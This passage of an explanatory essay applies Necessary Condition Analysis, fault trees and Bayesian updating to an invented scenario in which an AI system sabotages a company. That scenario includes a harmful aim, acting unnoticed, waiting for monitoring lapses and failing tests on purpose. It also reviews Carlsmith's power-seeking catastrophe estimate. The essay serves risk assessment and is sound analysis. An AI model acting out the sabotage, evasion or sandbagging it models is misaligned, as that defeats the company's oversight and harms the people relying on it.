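NCA keeps the scores. On a plot with X along the bottom and Y up the side, the upper-left corner is empty if high outcomes require high levels of X. *Chapter 5 NCA's mathematical backgrounds*, part of the method's online handbook, calls the border of this empty space the *ceiling* and writes it as:

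Y ≤ f(X)

Here the ceiling f(X) is the highest outcome Y possible at a given level of X. Cases can lie anywhere on or below the ceiling, so a high X does not guarantee a high Y. If the ceiling never falls as X rises, it also gives the lowest X that permits a given Y.

There are two usual ways to draw the line. The *step ceiling* (CE-FDH) stays level until it reaches a case with a higher outcome than any before it, then jumps to that outcome. The *regression ceiling* (CR-FDH) is a straight trend line through the points where the steps begin. *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, also from the handbook, suggests the step ceiling for scores with few levels and the regression ceiling for borders that look straight.

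For the seven systems, the step ceiling leaves these areas empty:

| Range of X | Ceiling | Empty area above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| 5 to 8 | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 0 |

The empty area totals 38 units. The *scope*, the rectangle that just contains all the cases, is 9 by 9, or 81 units. The *effect size*, d, is the empty area divided by the scope, or 38/81 = 0.47. By Dul's rough benchmarks, an effect size from 0.3 to 0.5 is large. The ceiling first reaches 6 at an X of 5, so on this evidence a sabotage score of 6 requires an X of at least 5.

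The regression ceiling for the same data is about Y = 1.27X − 1.07, with an effect size of 0.38. By this line, an outcome of 6 requires a level of 5.6, although system 4 achieved it with 5. Two of the seven systems lie above the regression line, while none lie above the step ceiling. A researcher looking for a general pattern may accept these exceptions, but an evaluator who used 5.6 as a safety threshold would clear system 4, which had already reached the dangerous outcome.

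### Could the corner be empty by chance?

NCA addresses this with a permutation test, described in *Necessary Condition Analysis* (Dul, van der Laan and colleagues, 2019). The analyst shuffles the Y scores among the cases many times, which breaks any link with X, and recalculates the effect size after each shuffle. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with an effect size at least as large as the observed one.

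Seven scores can be arranged in 5,040 ways. Only 10 of these leave 38 or more units empty, so *p* is 0.002. Even a sample of four cases can give a "significant" result, because the lowest possible *p* is then 1 in 24, below the conventional limit of 0.05. With three cases, the lowest possible *p* is 1 in 6.

### An eighth system

Now suppose that a developer releases an eighth system, which scores only 3 for long tasks but 7 for sabotage. Perhaps its developer trained it on a narrow set of skills that happen to suit the exercise. The empty area shrinks from 38 to 26 units, and d falls to 0.32. The required levels change as follows:

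| Sabotage score | X required, seven systems | X required, eight systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |

This is a *bottleneck table*, NCA's usual way of presenting a ceiling. An evaluator who had cleared every system with an X below 5 would have cleared the new one too. The permutation test did not reveal this risk because it tests whether X and Y are unrelated, not whether an exception is possible. Its *p*-value was 0.002 before the new system was added and is still only about 0.015 with it included.

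With a step ceiling, the level of X required for an outcome is the lowest X among observed systems that have reached that outcome. Observing a new system can lower this threshold but never raise it.

Some safety thresholds do come from observed systems. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a template for companies whose models lag behind the best. It treats a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if the model meets several conditions. For example, the model's general capability has to be below the frontier of early 2024, and it has to score substantially lower than the leading models of that time on inexpensive tests of the capabilities of concern. This implies that catastrophe requires at least roughly that much capability, which is a claim of necessity in degree. The template also requires that the company has not specially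 trained the model on chemical or biological data. That condition excludes narrow specialists, which are the models most likely to behave like the eighth system.

### Several conditions at once

NCA analyses each condition separately and then combines the ceilings. For conditions with levels x₁, x₂ and so on, the highest possible outcome is:

y = min fᵢ(xᵢ)

If a system's score for long tasks permits an outcome of 6 and its score for stealth permits only 3, the outcome cannot exceed 3. Improving the system's ability to carry out long tasks would make no difference until its stealth improved.

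*Chapter 4 Data analysis* illustrates this with 108 salespeople. Neither ambition nor sociability was necessary for sales performance up to 40% of its range. Ambition was necessary from 50% and sociability from 70%. One person scored 65 for ambition and 59 for sociability. The next level of sales required an ambition score of 55, which this person already had, and a sociability score above 59, so sociability was the bottleneck.

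The minimum rule suits AND gates but not OR gates. In the sabotage tree, harmful intent can come from the system (A) or from a person who misdirects it (M), so no level of either is necessary. Vis and Dul call such a pair a necessary OR-configuration and compare it to an apple pie, which needs green or red apples. They say NCA does not look for these pairs. NCA can therefore find only the path sets with one member, which are {K} in the full sabotage tree, and also {S} and {W} if the sample covers only work that someone effectively watches.

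### Comparison with Qualitative Comparative Analysis

Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) can find OR-configurations, as well as combinations that are sufficient. In its fuzzy-set version, every case has a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in sets such as "countries with strong high-tech exports". X is necessary for Y if no case belongs to Y more than it belongs to X. As real data are rarely so tidy, researchers calculate a *consistency* score, which *Chapter 5 Analysis of necessity*, from an online book on QCA, gives as:

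consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

QCA researchers usually call X necessary if its consistency is at least 0.9. Dividing the invented scores by ten gives a crude version of fuzzy membership (a real study would justify the conversion). Consistency is 0.94 for the first seven systems and 0.85 for all eight. Adding the eighth system therefore changes the QCA result from "necessary" to "not necessary", whereas under NCA there is still a requirement, at a lower level.

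Vis and Dul compared the methods on 76 cases from an earlier study of high-tech exports. Using QCA, they found no single necessary condition, although a large stock market came close, with a consistency of 0.891. Using NCA, they estimated an effect size of 0.23 for the stock market, and the required level rose with the outcome. An export score of 0.5 required a stock-market score of 0.10, while the maximum export score required 0.79. Four of the 76 cases lay above the ceiling line, with higher export scores than these requirements allow.

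QCA also found 12 necessary OR-configurations in the data, including "many cross-border mergers or a large stock market" and "*not* many cross-border mergers or a large stock market". Mergers evidently contributed little to either, since a large stock market was nearly necessary by itself. Anyone using QCA to search for path sets like {A, M} would need a reason from the threat scenario to accept a pair, not just a high score.

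Analysts using either method should check whether a necessary condition is also trivial. In a hypothetical table in the QCA book, air is present in all 5 cases with fire, but also in 120 cases without fire. Air is therefore necessary for fire but does not help distinguish cases with fire from cases without it. K becomes similarly uninformative once nearly every system under evaluation scores above the required level.

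### Thiem's objection and the admissions rule

In a 2018 comment, Alrik Thiem argued that NCA does not find what its developers say it finds. Thiem assumed that NCA looks for INUS conditions, factors that one sufficient combination needs even if others do not. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do*, Dul, Vis and Goertz (2018) replied that NCA was only ever meant to find conditions that belong to every sufficient combination.

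The dispute used invented data on 2,232 applicants to a university programme, constructed so that admission required a high score on an entrance test, the GRE:

| | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 0 | 0 | 264 |
| Not admitted | 768 | 768 | 432 |

Every admitted applicant had a high score, but 432 applicants with high scores were turned down. For a table, the effect size d is the number of empty cells divided by the largest number that could be empty in this pattern. Here that is 2 out of 2, so d is 1, the maximum. Thiem had obtained a different result. According to Dul and colleagues, one reason was that high scores were coded as 0 and low scores as 2, so the software tested whether admission required a *low* score. Thiem had also reported results from straight-line ceilings, which are unsuitable for a score with three levels.

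Dul and colleagues are convincing about the aim and the coding, but their reply shows how little of a threat scenario NCA can recover. Thiem counted more than 11,000 possible paths to admission, and NCA is not meant to find any of them. On the sabotage tree, NCA would not identify M, although M belongs to half of the minimal cut sets. Someone who took "not necessary" to mean "unimportant" would miss those cut sets.

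The admissions example is also unusually favourable because the requirement is a rule, so an applicant with a medium score will not be admitted next year unless the university changes it. Nothing similar ensures that the next AI system will need an X of 5. A better parallel would be a requirement to have permission before changing the company's code, which the company's own computers can enforce.

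### Empty corners without necessity

A longer-running criticism is that the upper-left corner can be empty even when X is not necessary. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, simulated 245,000 datasets in which X and Y were unrelated. When few cases had a low X and few had a high Y, hardly any had both, and NCA reported a large effect. Dul and colleagues accept this but reply that the permutation test detects such cases. This is a good reply, because shuffling keeps the lopsided scores and so produces equally empty corners.

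The test is less helpful when X and Y are related in some way other than necessity. Sorjonen and Melin (2019), in *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, simulated cases in which a high X ruled out a low Y, but a low X did not rule out a high Y. X was then sufficient in degree but not necessary, yet the test became more likely to give a significant result as the sufficiency effect grew. Dul and colleagues reply that a null hypothesis test can reject chance but cannot confirm any particular alternative. They call a low *p*-value a necessary but not sufficient condition for interpreting the empty space as necessity.

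The Erasmus Research Institute of Management (ERIM), which hosts the method's website, states in *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA* that researchers also need theoretical support and a minimum effect size, for example 0.1. Sorjonen and Melin doubt that the theory requirement is much of an obstacle, because people are good at justifying an association once they have seen it.

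In 2025 Sorjonen and Melin proposed a stricter comparison in *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis*. They generate many datasets with the same correlation between X and Y as the real data, but without built-in necessity. The effect sizes in these datasets form a "range of spuriousness", and a claim of necessity should require an effect above this range. Of 25 published effects they checked, 20 fell within the range.

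Their 2025 comment, *Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work*, applies the same comparison to a study by Ding and Kuvaas. Ding and Kuvaas had concluded that meeting basic psychological needs is necessary for employees' optimal development, but the effects were no stronger than expected from the correlations. A study that Dul co-wrote has the same problem. It had reported that feeling like a burden to others was necessary for suicidal thoughts, with an effect of 0.26. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on suicidal ideation*, calculated that correlation alone would produce an effect between 0.23 and 0.43. They propose that a general factor, mental health problems, could raise both scores without either being necessary for the other.

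An effect within the range does not disprove necessity, because a true requirement also tends to create a correlation. Sorjonen and colleagues claim only that such data do not support rejecting the null hypothesis that X is not necessary. They would not treat an effect above the range as proof of necessity either. *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) compares a claim of necessity to the claim that all swans are white, which nobody can prove without seeing every swan.

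AI evaluations are especially open to this criticism. In the invented data, the correlation between X and Y for the first seven systems is 0.94, so a largely empty corner is to be expected. Real capabilities also tend to improve together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* predicts that they will keep improving "quite generally" as long as growth and investment continue. A corner may therefore be empty because nobody has yet built a system that is poor at long tasks and good at sabotage, rather than because such a system is impossible.

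Larger samples are likely to include some cases that fall in the empty corner. *The Bare Necessities of NCA* (Feraco, 2026) simulated data with a constant correlation of about 0.40 and found that the average effect size fell from 0.201 with 250 cases to 0.172 with 10,000. Evaluators may have only a few dozen comparable systems, and estimates are least stable in samples that small.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

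The effect size d is defined only if X and Y each have a minimum and a maximum. For the seven systems, these were the lowest and highest observed scores. *Chapter 5 NCA's mathematical backgrounds* also allows a theoretical scope, which here would run from 0 to 10 on both scales. With the theoretical scope, the empty area is 57 units out of 100, and d rises from 0.47 to 0.57 without any new evidence about the systems. The required level of 5 for an outcome of 6 stays the same, so it is more useful to an evaluator than d.

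*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that they could no longer separate the best models. If the test for long tasks saturates, systems of very different ability share the top score, and the analysis cannot detect a requirement for more ability than the test measures. If the sabotage exercise saturates, the ceiling line gives no information about damage worse than the exercise can measure.

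The fineness of the scale also affects the effect size. In Feraco's simulations, increasing a questionnaire's answer categories from four to seven raised the average effect size from 0.080 to 0.165, although the underlying relationship stayed the same. Comparing effect sizes from two AI benchmarks with different scoring rules would therefore be unwise.

### A population that keeps changing

Users of NCA are supposed to state the domain in which a requirement holds, much as Mackie's causal field limits a causal claim. For AI, "systems of the kind tested so far" is a defensible domain, but evaluators want to know about the next system, which may have a new design, new training data or better tools. Several of the tested systems may also be versions of one model, so they offer less varied evidence than the same number of unrelated systems would.

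Another difficulty is that NCA tolerates exceptions. *Chapter 2 Theory*, from the handbook, allows a condition to be "typically" necessary, and Vis and Dul mention a suggestion that up to 5% of cases may be counterexamples. This is reasonable for advice to sales managers, who lose little if a few people succeed without ambition. But a threshold for AI systems has failed if one system in twenty can do catastrophic damage below it.

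### What compensation does

The handbook states that other factors cannot compensate for the absence of a necessary condition. This seems roughly right for some combinations of AI capabilities. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on automated advice for researchers, describes tests of 17 language models in which the weakest capability constrained performance on tasks that combined several. Those tests concerned the models' own capabilities, but in a threat scenario a person can supply what the model lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the path to harm as a ladder on which AI supplies some rungs and the rest depend on the climber's capabilities and resources.

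A ceiling from the handbook, Y = X₁ + X₂, shows the effect. Let X₁ be the system's own ability and X₂ the help it gets from people and tools, each from 0 to 10, so that Y can reach 20. NCA looks at X₁ alone, so its ceiling depends on the most help that any system in the sample received:

| Most help in the sample | Ceiling for X₁ | X₁ required for an outcome of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X₁ + 4 | 8 |
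| 7 | X₁ + 7 | 5 |
| 10 | X₁ + 10 | 2 |

Evaluators who gave their systems little help would report that an outcome of 12 requires an ability of 8, but someone with better tools could reach it with a system that scores 2. Below 2, the handbook's claim holds because even the maximum help is not enough. If people could always add more help, though, no level of X₁ would be necessary.

The minimum rule can also err in the other direction, by overstating the danger. With full ranges, a score of 2 on either factor permits an outcome of 12, so the rule gives a maximum of 12 for a system that scores 2 on both. The real maximum is 2 + 2, or 4. This error is safer than the one in the table, but it could lead a company to restrict a system that poses little threat.

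### Removing a prerequisite on purpose

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an application of NCA to AI evaluation data. For many prerequisites, evaluators can do better by changing a system and running it again. ERIM's *Chapter 3 Data* describes the social science equivalent, an experiment in which researchers manipulate a condition to make the outcome disappear. For K, evaluators could take a system that succeeds at the simulated sabotage, limit how long it can work without interruption, and see whether it still succeeds.

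The closest published work, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), uses interventions of this sort. It studies models that handle both images and text, and breaks their tasks into prerequisite tasks. Its necessity score is a lower bound on the *probability of necessity*, the chance that a success would have been a failure without the prerequisite. In the standard form of this bound, if a system succeeds in 80% of runs with the prerequisite and 20% without it, at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of its successes with the prerequisite depended on it.

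The bound applies to a stated setting of the other prerequisites, so it allows for the possibility that a different setting could compensate for a missing prerequisite. Evaluators can test this by repeating the experiment with better tools or a more skilled operator. If the system then succeeds in 80% of runs with the prerequisite and 70% without it, the guaranteed share drops to 12.5%, and the better tools or operator may be able to replace the prerequisite.

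## Putting probabilities on the tree

Cut sets, path sets and ceilings show what sabotage requires, but a company deciding whether to deploy a system also wants to know how likely sabotage is. An analyst can calculate this from the tree, given a probability for each basic event. In the invented example these are:

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| K: the system can carry out long tasks | 0.5 |
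| A: it has a harmful aim of its own | 0.1 |
| M: a person with access misdirects it | 0.05 |
| S: it can act unnoticed | 0.2 |
| W: it understands its situation | 0.6 |
| D: nobody effectively watches that work | 0.1 |

Assume for now that the events are independent, so that learning whether one holds would not change the probability of any other. (Common causes break this assumption.) For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the inputs. For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that the inputs do *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1:

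- Something directs the system towards harm (A OR M): 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145
- It gets past the people who watch (S AND W): 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Nobody stops it in time: 1 − 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.208
- Sabotage (T): 0.5 × 0.145 × 0.208 = 0.0151

The probability of sabotage is therefore about 1.5%. Working gate by gate like this gives the right answer only because each basic event appears once in the tree. If the same event appeared in two branches, the branches would not be independent.

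### Why adding up the cut sets gives too much

Analysts often start from the minimal cut sets instead. The probability of each set is the product of its members' probabilities:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| {K, A, S, W} | 0.0060 |
| {K, A, D} | 0.0050 |
| {K, M, S, W} | 0.0030 |
| {K, M, D} | 0.0025 |
| Sum | 0.0165 |

The sum is too high because more than one set can be complete at once. If a capable system has a harmful aim, a person misdirects it, and nobody watches, then {K, A, D} and {K, M, D} are both complete, and the sum counts that case twice. To correct this, the analyst subtracts the probability that both sets in each pair are complete, adds back the probability for each group of three, and subtracts the probability for all four. Here that gives 0.0165 − 0.00151 + 0.00012 − 0.00003 = 0.0151, as before.

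The correction is quick to compute for four cut sets but not for a large tree. Andrews and Lunt point out that 100,000 minimal cut sets would have about five billion pairs. Analysts therefore tend to use the plain sum, called the *rare-event approximation*, or a slightly tighter upper bound that treats the cut sets as independent. For the sabotage tree, the tighter bound is 0.0164.

Both shortcuts are inaccurate when the prerequisites are likely. Suppose K is certain, A, M and D each have a probability of 0.5, and S and W each have a probability of 0.8. The exact probability of sabotage is then 61.5%. The upper bound gives 74%, and the plain sum gives 114%, which is impossible.

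### Where the inputs come from

Engineers can often calculate a component's probability of failure from its record. Of the six events, only D much resembles such a component. For a fault that stays hidden until the next inspection, Andrews and Lunt multiply the failure rate by half the time between inspections. If the company's monitoring breaks down once every 15 months on average, and someone checks it every three months, a breakdown lasts about a month and a half, so the monitoring is down about a tenth of the time.

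Nothing similar is available for A. A probability of 0.1 expresses the analyst's confidence that this system has a harmful aim, not the fraction of systems that have one. Another analyst could assign 0.01 or 0.4 on the same evidence.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The estimate in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consists entirely of such judgements. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what gaining power would achieve). The top event is an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly a drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier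 premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
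| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it unstable. With low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Small increases in the first five premises, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the product.

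Writing the premises as a chain also makes the estimate easy to update. A reader who now accepts the first two as true can drop them and multiply Carlsmith's original figures for the other four, which gives 9.9%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that people who multiply probabilities along such a chain tend to get a result that is far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His usual example is a stage-by-stage forecast that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the Republican nomination in 2016.

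Part of the charge is that the analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the number of stages. People are reluctant to call anything 98% likely because it sounds overconfident. But if they give each stage 80%, the overall probability is about 11% with ten stages and 1% with twenty. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that someone who avoids such high numbers can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero by adding stages.

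The same thing can happen with the sabotage tree. Suppose a colleague splits K into planning, memory and error correction. To keep K at 0.5, the three probabilities would have to average about 0.79. If the colleague gives each of them a cautious-sounding 0.6, K falls to 0.22 and the probability of sabotage falls from 1.5% to 0.65%, although nobody has learned anything about the system.

The probability of a late stage should be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened, and a world where they have may be very different from the present one. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that even people who know this rule do not adjust enough. Imagining that Trump has won the first four stages changes a forecaster's mind less than watching him win them. By late March, prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. According to Arbital, that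 required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Few forecasters would have dared to give such high probabilities in advance.

In the sabotage tree, S has a probability of 0.2. If systems that can carry out long tasks are also better at acting unnoticed, the probability of S given K might be 0.35, which would make the probability of sabotage 2.1%.

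### What the charge leaves standing

The arithmetic itself is not a fallacy. For any events A, B and C, it is always true that:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If a catastrophe requires six things, its probability is the product of six conditional probabilities, however small that is. A forecaster who guesses the total directly is still guessing the chance that all six happen, but without examining each one. Carlsmith makes this point and adds that a bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better.

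He also took some precautions. All his premises are conditional, and the conditions clearly affected his numbers. He writes that the fourth premise becomes a lot more likely once the second and third are true, because people are then building dangerous systems that are tempting to deploy. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of stages didn't distort the estimate, since he deliberately made the versions agree and says he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

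The charge is therefore a reason to suspect that Carlsmith's estimate is too low, though it does not refute the estimate. An analyst can test the probability given to each late stage by imagining a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. If the number would look absurdly low to someone living in that world, the analyst should raise it.

### Stages or routes

Yudkowsky also objects that the listed stages may not all be necessary. Carlsmith accepts this about his own argument, because people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and a system that does not count as APS might still seek power. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. His estimate excludes catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking AI, such as those in which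 AI gives the wrong people power.

On a rival view, catastrophe has many separate routes, and safety requires a long list of things to go right. If so, the analyst should combine the routes under an OR gate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that disjunctive ("one or another") arguments like this can inflate a probability, just as long chains can shrink one. Ten independent routes with a probability of 2% each give a total of 18%. If the analyst finds 2% too extreme and writes 7% for each, the total is 52%.

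The problem also arises when the analysis starts from survival, as it does for Cappelen and colleagues. If each of their four protections has an even chance of holding, whatever happens to the others, the probability of destruction is 6%, and a fifth protection with the same odds would halve it. They acknowledge that the result depends on whether the layers of protection fail independently.

Most real scenarios combine AND and OR gates, as the sabotage tree does. Reluctance to use extreme numbers makes the probability estimates too low at its AND gates and too high at its OR gates, and there is no general rule about which error is larger. The dispute between the two views is mostly about the structure of the tree, so it has to be settled by arguing about which conditions each route needs.

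### Ranges instead of single numbers

An expert who is unsure whether the probability of A is 0.05 or 0.2 can give a range of values, with some more likely than others. The *Beta distribution* is convenient for this because it covers only the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. Beta(1, 9), for example, has an average of 0.1 and roughly represents the opinion of someone whose evidence amounts to one occurrence in ten cases. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a value for each event from its distribution, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times.

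Cybersecurity analysts already work in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) as the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. Its users split the risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. They estimate a distribution for each factor and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. But FAIR was built around human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable, and Jackson and colleagues object that such frameworks cannot represent AI systems that attack on their own or capabilities that improve quickly.

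SaferAI, to which most of Touzet and colleagues belong, wants AI developers to quantify whole scenarios, from the source of the risk to the harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts in a structured way, checking how well calibrated they are, and reporting the uncertainty. Benchmark scores serve as indicators, but experts still have to judge what a score implies for each step of an attack. For instance, they might estimate how likely an amateur is to break into a network with the help of a model that solves half the tasks in a hacking test. Touzet and colleagues say that more research is needed to establish validated links between laboratory scores and real-world risk, so for now the estimates depend mostly on expert judgement.

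It is easy to expect too much from the simulation. Suppose the six events in the sabotage tree have these distributions, whose averages are the original probabilities:

| K | A | M | S | W | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5) | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(2, 8) | Beta(6, 4) | Beta(1, 9) |

If the computer draws the values independently, the average probability of sabotage is still 1.51%. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, made the same point in 2008 about an official bioterrorism assessment. Experts had supplied a distribution for every probability, but the council showed that using only the averages would not have changed the analysis.

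The distributions also show the spread. A decision maker ought to know that the standard deviation here is 1.5 percentage points, as large as the average. This figure is probably too small if the experts' errors go in the same direction, as they could in the bow-tie model of losing control.

### Actors who choose

Unlike a pump, a person who wants to sabotage a company may wait for the moment when a failure would do the most damage, and so may an AI system with a harmful aim of its own. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

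Suppose a company's defences have two routes past them, each independently open with probability 0.3. An actor who picks one at random succeeds 30% of the time. An actor who can see which routes are open fails only when both are closed, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and so succeeds 51% of the time. With ten such routes, the first actor still succeeds 30% of the time, but the second succeeds 97% of the time.

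An OR gate with the inputs "route 1 is open" and "route 2 is open" gives the correct 51% for an actor who can see which routes are open. The analyst goes wrong by adding a guess about which route the actor will take. If each route gets an even chance, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 30%, which is right only for an actor who chooses without knowing which are open.

The same mistake can hide inside a single basic event. D has a probability of 0.1 because the monitoring is down a tenth of the time. That is the right figure for sabotage at a random moment, but a saboteur who can tell when the monitoring is down can wait. With one breakdown every 15 months on average, the probability of at least one within a year is 1 − e^(−12/15), or 55%. Using 0.55 for D raises the probability of sabotage from 1.5% to 4.4%. (This assumes that the monitoring works at the start of the year and that the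 saboteur notices the breakdown before the company does.)

### The dispute over terrorism

Risk analysts have argued about this problem since the US Department of Homeland Security published its first bioterrorism assessment in 2006. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree that ran from the decision to attack to the casualties. Experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' choices, such as the target and the pathogen, much as they would to an earthquake or a reactor fault.

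The National Research Council's review concluded that the department should not use the assessment until it had corrected the faults. For decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The analyst should work out what terrorists would do given their aims and what they can see of the defences. One chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes three ways to do this. In the simplest, the analyst keeps the event tree but, instead of guessing each terrorist decision, assumes the terrorist picks the option with the highest expected damage. The second is an optimisation model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees this and responds, and the defender then limits the damage. The third is a model based on game theory.

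Five members of the review committee restated the case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), arguing that multiplying a small probability for every choice makes each threat look negligible. Before 11 September 2001, experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and the product would have seemed insignificant. This example is not decisive, because any one detailed plot is improbable beforehand and a correct analysis would add up the probabilities of all the plots. A stronger objection, also made in the review, is that the experts' probabilities for the terrorists' choices did not depend on how much damage each choice would do.

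In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the usual approach, arguing that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011) answered with a counterexample in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can reduce that toll to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both.

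The attacker seems bound to choose B, so the defender should apparently protect against B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker then switches to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- Protecting only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Protecting against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

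The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct but led to the worse decision because they left out what the attacker would learn. If the attacker's research could shift the estimates only slightly, so that B always remained the better option for the attacker, protecting against B alone would be the right decision.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then gives up if neither would work. Their own numbers do not support this. Without defences, the probability of a successful attack is 72% whether the attacker can research both plans or only B. Researching A as well prevents only attempts that would have failed.

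Past attacks can mislead too. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11% of the time, so a defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers had nearly always chosen A, and ordinary attackers had mostly chosen B:

| Success rate | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% | 10% |
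| All attackers | 46% | 11% |

For both groups, B works about twice as well as A. Strengthening the defences against A would push attackers towards B, which works better for them. Records of AI misuse could have the same flaw if the most skilled people have so far favoured one kind of attack.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's point about scale is also valid. The National Research Council warned that perhaps none of its three alternatives would be adequate alone.

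The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox's better answer also uses probabilities, including a 60% chance that the attacker discovers that B would work. They object to assigning a probability to the attacker's choice without modelling how the attacker makes it. When the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, they recommend considering every plausible case and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For the sabotage tree, this would mean calculating the probability both for a saboteur who acts at random and for one who waits for a lapse. The defender would then plan for the second figure, 4.4%, unless there was good evidence that nobody inside the company, human or AI, could tell when the monitoring was down.

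## From a failed test to an absent prerequisite

Path sets show which prerequisites must be absent to rule out sabotage, but evaluators never observe absence directly. They have only a *negative finding*, a test result in which the prerequisite did not show up. A system can fail a test of long tasks (K) because it lacks the ability, because the evaluators gave it poor tools, or because it failed on purpose. How much the result should lower the probability of K depends on how often the test misses the ability in systems that have it.

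### Updating on one negative finding

Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(K given a negative finding) = P(K) × P(negative finding given K) / P(negative finding)

Suppose the test fails 20% of the systems that can carry out long tasks and all of the systems that cannot. K has a probability of 0.5, so 50 out of 100 comparable systems are capable. Ten of these fail the test, along with all 50 incapable systems. A failed test therefore lowers the probability of K from 0.5 to 10/60, or about 0.17. If the other probabilities stay the same, the probability of sabotage falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

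| Capable systems that the test misses | K after a negative finding | Sabotage after a negative finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.14% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.5% |

Only the first row gives the logical guarantee of the path set {K}. In the other rows, the path set still gives an upper limit on the probability of sabotage. Sabotage requires at least one member of every path set to be present, so its probability cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of the members of any one path set. If evaluators still see a 3% chance of a harmful aim (A) and a 4% chance that someone misdirects the system (M), the path set {A, M} limits the probability of sabotage to 7%.

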